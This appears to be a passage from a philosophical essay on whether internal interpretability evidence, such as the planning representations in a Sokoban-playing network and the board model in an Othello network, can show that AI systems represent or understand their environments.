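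The theorem is about agents that keep performing well when their surroundings change. Bush and colleagues instead left the board unchanged and altered the network's plan, and the agent then took a longer route although the short one was still open. Interpreting this result doesn't require assuming that the agent would act well.

The warning applies more directly to how researchers handle failures. Suppose someone edits what seems to be an agent's internal map and the agent does nothing sensible. They could conclude that it isn't a map, or that it is one but the agent planned badly with it. If they accept every success as evidence of a map and explain every failure as bad planning, no result can count against their conclusion. The same is true if they try hundreds of edits and report only the few that worked. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by deciding beforehand what will count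 as failure and publishing the results of random edits alongside those of the intended ones.

### Does it matter how a system gets its results?

In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (2024), the philosopher Alex Grzankowski argues that studying inputs and outputs alone is the wrong way to find out whether a system is intelligent. He was responding to Microsoft researchers who had given the language model GPT-4 tests inspired by psychology and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence.

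Grzankowski accepts that behavioural tests work on children and crows. But we also know that a crow's brain shares an evolutionary history with ours and works in similar ways, which makes it more likely that its tool use has the same explanation as ours. We don't have that knowledge about a language model, which was also trained on far more text than any person has read. So a test that is good enough for a child may not be good enough for GPT-4.

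His other argument is that a mimic can behave intelligently without being intelligent. Block's machine is one example, but it only follows a script, and a language model is more flexible. Grzankowski therefore adds a story by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which a very clever octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable between two castaways. It learns which signals tend to follow which and starts answering in the castaways' place, without knowing that any signal refers to a coconut. The octopus is flexible, but the meaning of the signals plays no part in how it handles them.

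To explain how meaning could play a part, he turns to the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose a state in an animal's brain reliably occurs when there is fruit overhead. If reaching up in that state gets the animal fruit, learning will strengthen the link between the state and the reach. The state now causes the reach *because* it indicates fruit, and for Dretske this makes it a representation of fruit. Training presumably kept the Sokoban network's arrows because they helped the network guide boxes to targets, so on this account they are good candidates for representations.

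Grzankowski then compares two networks that researchers had examined internally. Neither learned from reward, but he thinks they show what behaviour leaves out. The language model GPT-2 Small correctly supplies "Mary" to finish a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John then gives some milk to someone. Kevin Wang and colleagues found that it does so roughly by listing the names, dropping any that occur twice and giving the one that remains. Grzankowski says this is closer to mechanical pattern matching than to knowing what giving is. The Othello network, by contrast, had an internal record of the board, and when researchers changed a square in that record, its predicted moves changed to match. He counts this as a real spark of intelligence, if the finding holds up.

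One reply is that we can only interpret internal findings through behaviour. Bush and colleagues could call the 32 numbers at a square of the Sokoban network's memory a plan only because the numbers matched what the agent did later. They also judged their interventions by what the agent did next. Dretske's account depends on behaviour too, because a state comes to represent fruit through what it makes the animal do and what follows.

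Further behavioural tests could also have exposed Grzankowski's examples. For the prompt "John and Mary went to the shops. John had no money, so she lent some to", the rule about repeated names gives "Mary", but the right answer is "John". Grzankowski himself describes how investigators used behavioural tests alone to expose Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. They varied who asked the questions and whether Hans could see, and found that he got the answers right only when the questioner knew them.

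This reply shows that internal evidence can't replace behavioural evidence. It doesn't show that behaviour is enough, since two systems could behave identically in every situation and still work differently inside. Grzankowski is right that behaviour can't *prove* intelligence if intelligence depends on the process that produces the behaviour. He is less convincing if he means that a machine's behaviour can't be good evidence of intelligence. Knowing how a program was built, how much it can store and what it was trained on can rule out many kinds of mimicry, much as knowing about evolution can rule them out in crows.

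### Which standards can internal evidence decide?

Internal evidence is most useful for deciding whether a system uses a model whose structure matches the world's. Behaviour can show that a policy contains the relevant information, but intervening on the system's internals can show whether its choices depend on a particular internal record of that information. The evidence that the Sokoban network uses such a model is strong, because its internal arrows correspond to real routes on the board and changing them changes where it goes.

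The two facts that Bush and colleagues probed for concern what the agent will do and where the boxes will go as a result. A full transition function would give the result of every possible move. In this respect the two facts resemble the successor representation, which stores the states a learner expects to visit if it behaves as usual. But a stored prediction of that kind would not change while the agent stood still, and the network's routes did. To revise its routes this way, the network needs some information about which pushes are possible. The filters that Taufeeque and colleagues described may contain that information, but nobody has shown that the network could predict the result of a push that no sensible route would include.

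Internal evidence can't show whether a system performs reliably when conditions change, because reliability is a fact about behaviour. A researcher might find a detailed model inside a network that fails when the walls change colour. To show that a system has a causal model, a researcher needs to change the surroundings, as Bush and colleagues did by adding and removing walls, as well as the network.

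Whether the network understands Sokoban depends on which account of understanding one uses. By Freeborn's standard, it probably has some understanding of how to get boxes to targets, since it derives new routes from a compact internal model that the network itself uses. But it ignored a removed wall in some puzzles, which suggests that this understanding has gaps. If understanding requires a grasp of reasons, it also matters whether the network can identify *why* a route fails, which no probe has tested. The experiments also don't settle whether the network has any subjective experience.

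For some people, no experiment on a system's internals could matter. Searle would regard even a complete account of the network's calculations as a longer list of rules for handling symbols, and someone who thinks understanding is purely an ability has no need to look inside. Internal evidence can change the minds of people who think only some processes amount to understanding, but they have to say which processes qualify before anyone looks.
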